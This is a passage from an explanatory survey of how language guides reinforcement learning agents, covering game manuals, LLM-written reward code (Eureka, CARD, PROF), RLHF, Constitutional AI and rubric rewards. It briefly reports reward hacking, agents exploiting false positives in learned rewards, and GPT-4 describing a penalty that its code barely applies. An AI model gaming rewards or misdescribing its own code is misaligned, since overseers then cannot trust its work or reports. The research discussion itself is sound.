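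The program did have one hint, a set of features for exact matches between words in the manual and labels in the game. Of the game's 256 labels, 135 appeared in the manual. Without this hint, the program still won 49.0% of games within 100 steps, down from 53.7%.

The table shows how often different versions beat the built-in opponent. Each version played 200 games in the 100-step test, where an unfinished game counts as a failure to win, and 100 full-length games.

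| Version | Won within 100 steps | Won in full games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear value function, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Full program, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | not measured |
| Manual, but no labelling of words | 46.7% | not measured |
| Full program with the manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The manual doubled the win rate in full games. (The 2011 conference papers had reported higher rates for every version, because a bug made the game crash more often when the program was losing.) But the 100-step column suggests that much of the gain had little to do with reading. With the manual's words in random order, the program's win rate was 14 percentage points higher than that of the network without text. The shuffled version has as many parameters as the full program, which presumably helps in itself, and it still contains words such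 as "irrigate" that can match an action. Putting the words back in order added another 13 points, which is the better estimate of what the sentences contributed.

Labelling words adds seven points to the win rate, but each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this difference could be chance. The evidence that the amount of text matters is better, because the win rate rose roughly in line with the share of the manual's sentences that the program received.

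Branavan and colleagues tested whether the program could tell the manual from unrelated text by mixing it with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The program picked sentences from the manual 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps. The manual is written for beginners and concentrates on the opening, and the program also used it most early in the game. When the researchers took the text away after 50 steps, the program won 53.3% of games, practically the same as with the manual throughout. They did not measure how often it would win with an unrelated document in place of the manual.

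After each move, the program reset all its weights to zero and relearned what words like "river" and "irrigate" referred to, because keeping the old weights had brought no improvement. The researchers suspected that the game changes too much from one stage to the next, for instance when a new technology arrives. Relearning was practical only because the program could save the game and replay it from the same point hundreds of times, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do.

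### Descriptions that carry over to new games

Knowledge of what words mean is more useful if the agent can apply it to new games. Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola studied this kind of transfer in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using two-dimensional games in which each creature or object has a short description. Luketina and colleagues give the example of a spider described as a "randomly moving enemy" and a scorpion described as "an enemy who chases you". The agent learns how each description relates to the behavior of the creature or object.

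Suppose an agent has learned in one game that things described as "chasing you" come closer at every step. If it meets an unfamiliar creature with a similar description in a new game, it can keep its distance from the start, whereas an agent without the text might have to be caught several times first. The description gives information about $T$, the probabilities of what happens next, and leaves the choice of action to the agent. It therefore remains useful if the goal changes, for example from avoiding the creature to luring it into a trap. Because each description is attached to its object, the agent also doesn't have to search through a long manual.

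An agent can still do well on such a benchmark by memorising how particular creatures behave. In *RTFM* (2020), Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette removed that option by generating new rules for every episode. The agent gets a goal, such as defeating a certain team of monsters, and a short document that lists which monsters belong to which team and which items work against which type. An episode might call for this chain of reasoning:

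1. The goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest.
2. According to the document, goblins belong to that order.
3. The goblin in this room is a poison monster.
4. According to the document, gleaming items beat poison monsters.
5. The agent should pick up the gleaming sword and then fight the goblin.

In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and gleaming items may be useless against poison, so an agent that ignores the document has to guess, even if it remembers past episodes. The text is therefore part of the task, but the agent still learns from reward. Over many episodes, it learns how to use a document to find the current rules. The agent's network combined the goal, the document and the view of the room, and it handled rules it had not seen in training. However, a program generated the documents from templates, so they were much more regular than the Civilization manual.

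### What pretrained language models changed

All these agents had to learn the meaning of their words through play, but a language model has already learned a great deal about words from other text. In 2019 Luketina and colleagues suggested that an agent stuck at a door could have a language model complete the sentence "to open the door, I need to..." and act on the answer.

*SPRING* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, used a language model to choose every action in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The program gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the source text of the paper that introduced Crafter. At every step, it also gave the model a written description of the scene and asked it a series of questions, each building on earlier answers and ending with which action to take. Without any training on the game, the system outscored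 reinforcement learning agents that had trained for a million steps.

GPT-4 may also have learned from other text that a Minecraft player needs wood before a pickaxe, so we can't credit SPRING's performance entirely to the paper. Unlike the earlier systems, SPRING didn't use scores to adjust its model, so if the model misread a rule, it could make the same mistake in every game.

A language model can also guide an agent that keeps learning from its own experience. Agents that explore by trying random actions waste most of their time, because few actions help. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl used techniques from machine translation to steer exploration in the arcade game Frogger. Their agent did better than an ordinary Q-learner in unfamiliar versions of the game.

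Du and colleagues' ELLM (2023) used a large language model for the same purpose. The program describes the agent's situation in words and asks the model for sensible things to try. If the agent stands near a tree, the model might suggest chopping it down. The program then compares a short caption of what the agent has just done with the suggestions, and gives the agent an extra reward if one is close enough in meaning. Repeating an achievement earns no further reward, so the agent moves on to other suggestions.

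These suggestions don't have to be correct. The agent learns to do many things a person would find plausible, and some prove useful when it later trains on the game's own score. A bad suggestion wastes some practice time. The method's main weakness is that it can reward only what its captions can describe.

### Choosing between an instruction and a description

Someone who wants to help an agent can name the action to take or describe something about the world. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each is better. In their model, a guide sends one message to a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The tourist visits $H$ patches and takes one mushroom from each, but the guide can see only the first patch. The value of a message, averaged over the trip, is

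$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the expected reward in an average unknown patch. The horizon $H$ is the number of patches, which measures how long the agent will have to act on its own.

There are nine kinds of mushroom. A green cap is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and a solid colour changes nothing. Each patch has three different kinds. In this example, the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a spotted blue one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). For simplicity, we assume the tourist follows the message literally and chooses at random when it doesn't determine which mushroom to pick.

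The tourist earns 1 point in this patch when told to "take the spotted red one". In later patches, the same instruction earns an average of 0.25 points, because only a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom and the tourist guesses in the rest. The description "blue is worth −2" also leads the tourist to the spotted red mushroom in this patch, and it earns an average of 0.96 in later patches. "Green is worth +2" doesn't help in this patch, where guessing earns −0.67 on average, but it earns an average of 1.29 in later patches because 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom.

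| Message | Total for 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.89 | 9.68 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.62 | 3.19 | 10.90 |

For a single patch, no message beats the instruction. With two patches, the description of blue is better, and with seven or more, the best message is about green, a colour the guide can't currently see. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in simulations where the tourist chooses a little less predictably. Instructions did better when a patch held more mushrooms, since naming a mushroom always settles the choice, while describing one feature often leaves several candidates.

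People adapt their messages in much the same way. In an experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing messages from menus. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were two or four. Their one departure from the model was that they generally told the truth, whereas a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1.

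A listener can learn more from an instruction by asking why the guide gave it. "Take the spotted red one" suggests that spots or red caps are good, or that the alternatives are bad. It also suggests that the guide is thinking only of this patch, so the tourist shouldn't infer too much from it. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that estimates the guide's horizon and the mushrooms' values together. Given the participants' messages, it averaged 0.94 points in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. All of the improvement came from instructions, and the extra inference slightly reduced the reward on descriptions.

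The researchers also let the tourist keep learning from the mushrooms it picked, starting from the message. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. After 25 mushrooms, a learner without any message had lost 12.14 points, one that took the message literally had lost 10.23, and one that also estimated the guide's horizon had lost 9.55. A single sentence reduced regret by up to about a fifth, although the tourist still learned mostly from experience.

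A description leaves the agent to work out the best action for itself. That takes no planning when picking mushrooms, because one choice doesn't affect the next patch. It is much harder in a game like Civilization II, where the benefit of a decision may come many turns later. An agent that plans poorly may do better with an instruction, even when it will face many situations alone.

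## Turning a description of the task into a reward

BabyAI can check whether the blue key lies next to the green ball because its designers wrote a rule for every phrase in its small grammar. An instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks" is harder to check because the L can stand anywhere on the board, in any orientation, with blue blocks scattered around it. The checking program has to accept all of these arrangements and no others. Few programmers would know how to start writing a check for "clean up the desk".

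Researchers have found three ways to get a reward from a sentence describing the task. They can train a network to recognise success, give the agent small rewards for behaviour that matches the sentence, or have a language model write the scoring program.

### Learning to recognise success

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) described AGILE, a method that trains an agent's network alongside a classifier that rewards it. The agent follows instructions by moving blocks around a small grid. The classifier $D(c,s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. Its positive examples are instructions paired with pictures of the finished arrangement, and its negative examples are states the agent reached while attempting the instruction. The agent earns 1 on every step where $D$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

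The agent's own states are useful negative examples because they include near misses. Suppose the instruction is "put a red circle above a blue square" and the negative examples are random boards. On most random boards the two shapes are far apart, so the classifier can do well by learning only that they should touch. The agent then earns its reward even when it puts the circle below the square, so it has no incentive to correct the placement. AGILE adds those boards to the negative examples, so the classifier has to learn the difference between above and below.

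Even rare false positives can mislead an agent. Suppose a classifier accepts every goal state but also 1% of all other states, and only one in 1,000 of the states an untrained agent visits is a goal state. About ten of every eleven rewards are then mistakes. Training makes the actions that led to those rewards more likely, so wrongly accepted states make up a growing share of the agent's experience, even though the classifier is still 99% accurate on random states.

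Early in AGILE's training, the classifier's false positive rate was between 20% and 50%. Yet the agent learned faster than one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the lenient classifier gave the agent something to learn from early on. Continued training on the agent's latest states made the classifier stricter, and its accuracy peaked at 99.5%.

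As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but training still labels them as failures. The researchers therefore ranked the agent's states by $D$ and used only the lowest-scoring 25% as negative examples. When they kept a larger share, performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many states also has a drawback, because the highest-scoring ones include the most convincing false positives.

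With the 25% setting, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of attempts to follow 990 instructions about the positions of blocks. Reaching that rate took more than 100,000 example goal states, and with 8,000 the agent succeeded in only 60% of attempts. In a second task, which was to build shapes such as an L, nobody wrote a reward function, and people judged the final boards. The agent built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks, but in only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

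A reward model may also remain useful after a policy stops working, because what counts as success often stays the same when the way to achieve it changes. After the researchers made red squares impossible to move, the policy's success rate on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old, frozen reward model raised it to 69%.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tested this idea in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The reward network has parameters $\theta$, and each update moves them in the direction

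$$\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_D(s,a)-\rho^*_\theta(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_D$ is how often action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the demonstrations, and $\rho^*_\theta$ is how often it occurs there under the best policy for the current reward. The update raises the reward for state-action pairs that are more frequent in the demonstrations than under that policy, and lowers it for those that are less frequent.

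In houses not used in training, behaviour based on the learned reward succeeded in 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a policy trained to copy the correct actions. The learned reward had an advantage in this comparison, because it was paired with an exact planner that had a complete map of the new house, while the copying policy had only what it saw. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm replaced the planner, success fell to 8.0%.

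Much of that drop came from the difficulty of exploring. A reward network trained directly on the true rewards did little better, at 9.2%. Adding guidance towards the goal, computed from the map, raised that network's result to 57.5%, but raised the result for inverse reinforcement learning to only 14.9%. The inferred reward contained many small, meaningless variations. A planner can ignore them because it accounts for the large reward at the goal, but they may mislead a learner that hasn't yet found the goal.

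The learned reward also had a common false positive. In tasks such as "move pan to living room", it often rewarded the agent for reaching the living room without putting the pan down. This may be because every demonstration passes through that state just before the task is complete.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) applied the approach to the human-written directions in Room-to-Room. It added a network that generates new goal descriptions for existing routes, which gives the reward model more varied sentences to learn from. The method outperformed several baselines by a large margin.

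### Paying for progress that matches the sentence

Even a perfect success classifier helps little if the agent never succeeds. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points until reaching a key, which requires crossing platforms, climbing ladders and avoiding a skull. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) ran a standard algorithm on the game for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, and it scored 0.

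Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used instructions to reward intermediate steps in a task. They cut recordings of people playing a game into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write an instruction for each, such as "go left jumping once". They then used this data to train a network, LEARN, to predict whether an instruction matches how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions. The predicted probability of a match minus that of a mismatch is $\Phi$, which lies between −1 and 1.

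An obvious way to use $\Phi$ is to pay the agent whenever it rises. But an agent could then earn unlimited reward by repeatedly raising and lowering it. Potential-based shaping prevents this by adding the following amount to the ordinary reward for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.394$. If it then returns to the earlier state, it receives $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.402$, so the two rewards sum to $-0.008$.

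The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. In the discounted sum, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0 at the end of an episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. With $\Phi(s_0) = 0.2$, policies that would have returned 0.8 and 0.5 now return 0.6 and 0.3, so their ranking doesn't change. In LEARN, $\Phi$ depends on past actions instead of the game's state, but Goyal and colleagues treat the action counts as part of the state and prove that the best policy still doesn't change.

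So if LEARN misreads a sentence, it can slow learning, but it can't make the wrong behaviour optimal. This requires a separate reward for success. Without one, every policy would earn the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping can't replace a success classifier.

The researchers tested LEARN on 15 tasks in the game, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a certain place. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had succeeded 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 without it, an increase of 69% (the paper's summary gives 60%). Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one.

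For "climb down the ladder", the language reward was negatively correlated with every common action except moving down, so it discouraged useless moves. The reward worked worst on descriptions containing the word "jump", perhaps because players usually jump while also moving left or right. LEARN receives only the frequencies of actions, so it can't distinguish "jump, then go down" from "go down, then jump", or an agent approaching the ladder from one approaching the skull. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended the method, and its agent completed 15 tasks from the game more often on average than an agent trained with the original.

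### Having a language model write the reward

LEARN needed thousands of annotated clips from one game, but a language model that can program needs only a sentence describing the task and a list of the quantities the simulator provides, such as the position of a robot's hand. It can then write a dense reward, which gives the agent a score at every step. For opening a cabinet, the reward might subtract the distance between hand and handle, add the angle of the door, and add a bonus once the door is open.

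*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write such programs for 17 simulated robot-arm tasks. On 13 of them, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on expert-written rewards. The system also ran each program and returned any error messages to GPT-4, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none.

The task description itself can be ambiguous. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system trained it to lie the wrong way up, which the instruction hadn't ruled out. A user could watch a video of the result and correct this in one sentence, and the system then wrote a new reward and trained a new policy.

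Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person watching the video with training statistics. Their loop works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which must report its components separately.
2. The system trains a policy on each function that runs.
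3. A fitness function, written by the benchmark's designers, scores each policy. For opening a cabinet, it checks whether the door has moved far enough.
4. The system takes the best reward function and lists how its components, the success rate and the episode length changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives this list with the code and writes 16 revised functions, and the loop repeats.

In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward included $e^{v}$ for forward speed $v$ and $e^{h}$ for the height $h$ of the torso. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4's analysis was that the height term was having little effect. It changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$ and added a penalty for using energy. At the speed that had given a speed term of 204, the new term was about 2.9, so the other terms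 mattered more. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the statistics, average performance on the nine Isaac benchmark tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of the loop also did better than generating the same number of functions in a single round.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed human-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52% across all the tasks. The 83% appears to include ties, since their detailed results list Eureka as equal to or better than the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, and the training settings had been tuned for those rewards. However, Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions per task and keep the best, so the result compares a large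 automated search with finished human work.

Eureka also assumes that someone has already written a test of success, called a fitness function. It turns that test into a reward that is easier to learn from, and when the test and the task description disagree, it follows the test. In the benchmark's DoorOpenInward task, for example, the description is to close an open door, but the fitness function rewards opening it.

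The explanation that accompanies the code does not always match it either. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For speeds $\omega$ above 5, the penalty in the code is $e^{-10(\omega-5)}$. This is about 0.9 at a speed of 5.01 but less than 0.01 at 5.5, so it barely penalizes the fastest spins. The fitness score still improved, from 9.29 to 10.43.

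Later systems try to reject bad reward code before training on it. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, which trains a policy on its first reward function and saves both successful and failed attempts. It then scores those attempts with each revised function. If the successes don't usually score higher than the failures, the language model has to revise the code again before any new training. CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 tasks and used about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

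*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) handles cases where there is no simulator to train in, only a fixed set of unscored recorded attempts and one expert demonstration. It scores each candidate reward function by how often the function ranks the demonstration above the recorded attempts and above copies of the demonstration with random noise added. The score is the average of the two rates, so a function that ranks the demonstration above 90% of the recordings and 70% of the noisy copies scores 0.8. The language model then compares the best and worst functions and rewrites the best.

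On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, policies trained with PROF's rewards scored 725 in total, compared with 692 for policies trained with the benchmark's original rewards. However, the researchers chose the highest-scoring recording in each set as the expert, which guaranteed that the assumption that the expert beats the other recordings was true. Results peaked after one round of reward revision for walking and running and after two for mazes, then declined. The researchers attribute the decline partly to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing the task.

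### Testing a generated reward

Tayal and colleagues list what generated reward code must do: compile, run and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two. For the third, a tester can collect attempts that people have already judged, as CARD does, and make sure that they include near misses. For "move the cup to the bed", the set might look like this:

| Attempt | Succeeds? | Likely fault if it scores as high as a success |
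|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the bed | Yes | None |
| Stands by the bed holding the cup | No | Pays for arriving |
| Puts a vase on the bed | No | Ignores which object it is |
| Puts the cup on the bed, then takes it away | No | Pays for the event and not the final result |

The comparison should use the total reward of each attempt. CARD compares the average per step, because successful episodes often end early and so have less time to collect reward. But the agent learns to maximise the total. Suppose a success takes 20 steps at 0.5 per step, and a failure lasts 100 steps at 0.3. The success has the higher average, but it totals only 10 and the failure totals 30, so the agent gets more reward by never finishing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the totals become 9.1 and 19.0, so the failure still scores higher. Adding a bonus of 13 on the last step of the success would then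 give it the higher discounted total. In a door-unlocking task, CARD's second revision added a large reward for completion, along with other changes, and the success rate rose considerably.

A fixed set of attempts can reveal only the faults the tester thought of, whereas an agent in training searches for any behaviour that earns reward. The tester should therefore train several agents on the finished reward, preferably for longer than the intended use requires, and have people who know only the sentence describing the task judge whether the highest-scoring attempts succeed. If the reward keeps rising while the share judged successful stays flat or falls, the agents have probably found a false positive. The tester can then add the failed attempts to the set of known failures, just as AGILE adds the agent's own states to its negative examples.

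The judges should also be independent of any test used to help choose the reward. Eureka's humanoid policy had a high fitness score because it ran fast. When Ma and colleagues showed 20 people videos of that policy and one trained with written human feedback, a large majority preferred the second, which ran a little more slowly but with a steadier gait.

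## Turning judgements of behaviour into numbers

Judging behaviour is often easier than specifying it in advance, as with the steadier gait of Eureka's humanoid. But a policy gradient needs a number for each action or attempt, and converting a judgement into a number loses some of the information in the judgement.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain, and it lists possible causes and suggests seeing a doctor next week. A reviewer comments: "The causes are right, but it should start by telling the person to call an ambulance." This comment contains a verdict, a reason, a location in the answer and a correction. The coarsest way to train on such judgements uses only the verdict.

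### Choosing the better of two attempts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. A reward model then learned to score behaviour so that its scores predicted these choices. If the clips have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

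$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the model gives two clips scores of 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result.

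A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so after many comparisons the reward model can learn which steps people like, even though nobody has rated the steps individually.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and the method did as well as that on only some of them. It could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

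Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They produced InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
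3. The model answered new prompts, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so it carries at most 18.5 bits of information. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

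The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements it had not been trained on.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between people as noise. If 73% of people prefer short answers and 27% prefer long ones, the reward model learns to score short answers about 1.0 higher. It would learn the same difference if everyone preferred short answers but picked them only 73% of the time. Training on this reward then pushes the policy to give short answers to everybody, including the people who consistently want long ones.

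A comparison also omits the reason for the choice. The reviewer might prefer another chest-pain answer because it mentions an ambulance, but that answer may also be longer and more polite. The reward model has to learn from other comparisons which difference mattered, and it can easily learn the wrong one.

A policy optimized against this imperfect model can exploit its mistakes. InstructGPT's training therefore included the KL penalty used earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the penalty subtracts $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward model's score.

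If training makes an answer 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is $6.9\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answer loses 0.69 points, so a small advantage in the reward model's score doesn't outweigh the penalty for such a large change.

### Letting a language model apply written principles

It is hard to tell what the developers wanted from tens of thousands of comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote their aims down as 16 short principles about avoiding harm and had a language model apply them. Their method has two stages, and only the second is reinforcement learning.

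In the first stage, a model answers a prompt likely to elicit something harmful. It then criticises its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After four rounds of criticism and revision, the researchers train a model to imitate the revised answers. This stage uses no score, and the criticism affects training only through the revised text. Large models produced about equally harmless revisions without writing a critique first, and many of their critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Critiques helped smaller models more.

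In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate language model reads them along with a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the training label for a reward model. If the language model gives the first answer a probability of 73%, the reward model learns to score that answer about 1.0 higher than the second. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these AI-generated comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the training worked as in ordinary RLHF.

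They also tried having the judging model reason in words before it chose. This made large models more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But the reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, so the probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. Training on these probabilities led to extreme answers. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why. A label of 99% requires a score difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$, while a label of 60% requires only 0.41. The limit also removes information about how much better one answer is, because a clear case and a close one can get the same label. The reward model learns only which answer to favour, and by a small margin, however detailed the judge's reasoning was.

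Crowdworkers rated the final models as more harmless than models trained on human labels about harm. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the evaluators were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones. The contractors who had produced the human labels earlier had no such instruction and probably favoured evasive answers.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A general principle about harm doesn't tell the judge that a good answer about chest pain should mention an ambulance. A rubric written for the particular prompt can. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A judging model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

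$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The following example applies the researchers' weights to two possible answers about chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists the warning signs (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
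| Explains what tests to expect (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving a firm diagnosis (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Answer B scores higher even though it leaves out the one thing that could save the person's life, because the sum lets other merits outweigh the essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights may be brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the failure to mention an ambulance as decisive, but it is harder to tell how the judge reached its score.

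They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The table compares different kinds of help for the judge.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
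| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more. Because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, it may favour models trained this way. But in a separate science experiment, rubric training improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with a relative gain of up to 7% over direct scoring. Similarity between training and test rubrics can't explain that gain.

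A rubric can preserve the reason for a judgement, but only if someone thought to include that reason in advance. The policy still receives one number for the whole answer. If an answer lists causes accurately but doesn't mention calling an ambulance, the points lost for that omission also count against the accurate list.

### Inferring a reward from comments

A comment on a particular attempt can mention things that a rubric leaves out. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studies how people comment and how a program can turn their comments into a reward function. In the study's game, a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher, who alone can see the values, sends the learner chat messages after each round.

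First, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each. Teachers praised or criticised the learner's last attempt in 63% of rounds and described the shapes in 34%. They named a better move, such as going to another corner, in only 6%. They tended to describe the shapes at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The program uses an existing sentiment analyser to turn each message into a number $\zeta$ between −30 and 30. It then works out which shapes the message refers to. "Good job" refers to the shapes the robot has just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "yellow is bad" to yellow shapes. Finally, it uses linear regression to find values $w$ that explain the sentiment:

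$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

The vector $f$ records how much the message refers to each kind of shape. Suppose the robot collects a pink square and a blue circle, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of 17. The praise doesn't specify a shape, so the program estimates each at about 16. If the teacher then calls blue circles bad, with a sentiment of −16, the estimate for blue circles falls to about −15. The estimate for pink squares rises to about 45, because the program now attributes the earlier praise to them. These estimates exceed the game's range of points because they measure how positive the teacher's words were.

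In a second study, 148 new participants each taught one of three programs. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Regression on the literal meaning | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0 |
| Regression with assumptions about how people speak | 42.8 |
| Human learner, from the first study | 44.3 |

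If a teacher just wrote "pink circles", the third program treated this as praise, and it lowered its estimates for shapes the teacher didn't mention. These two assumptions brought its performance close to that of the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. The neural network often misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

The method assigns one sentiment to each message segment and relies on hand-written rules to identify shapes and places. A language model can interpret more varied comments. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) used a language model to label individual states as good (1) or bad (0), given each comment, the agent's path and the positions of landmarks. For "the start is good, but the end is bad", the model can label the early states good and the late ones bad, whereas an overall sentiment score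 might be near zero.

In their study, 26 people commented on an agent crossing a grid. The agent was supposed to follow a ten-step path that only the people could see. The system started by giving each square a 50% chance of being on the path. One positive label raised this to 75%, and one negative label lowered it to 25%. After each comment, the agent planned the path with the highest estimated reward.

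The first comments worked poorly because people wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", and the language model couldn't locate the path or the star. The researchers then briefly instructed participants to refer to numbered steps or landmarks. One participant wrote "Go above the clock and then through the toilet", which identified squares the model could locate.

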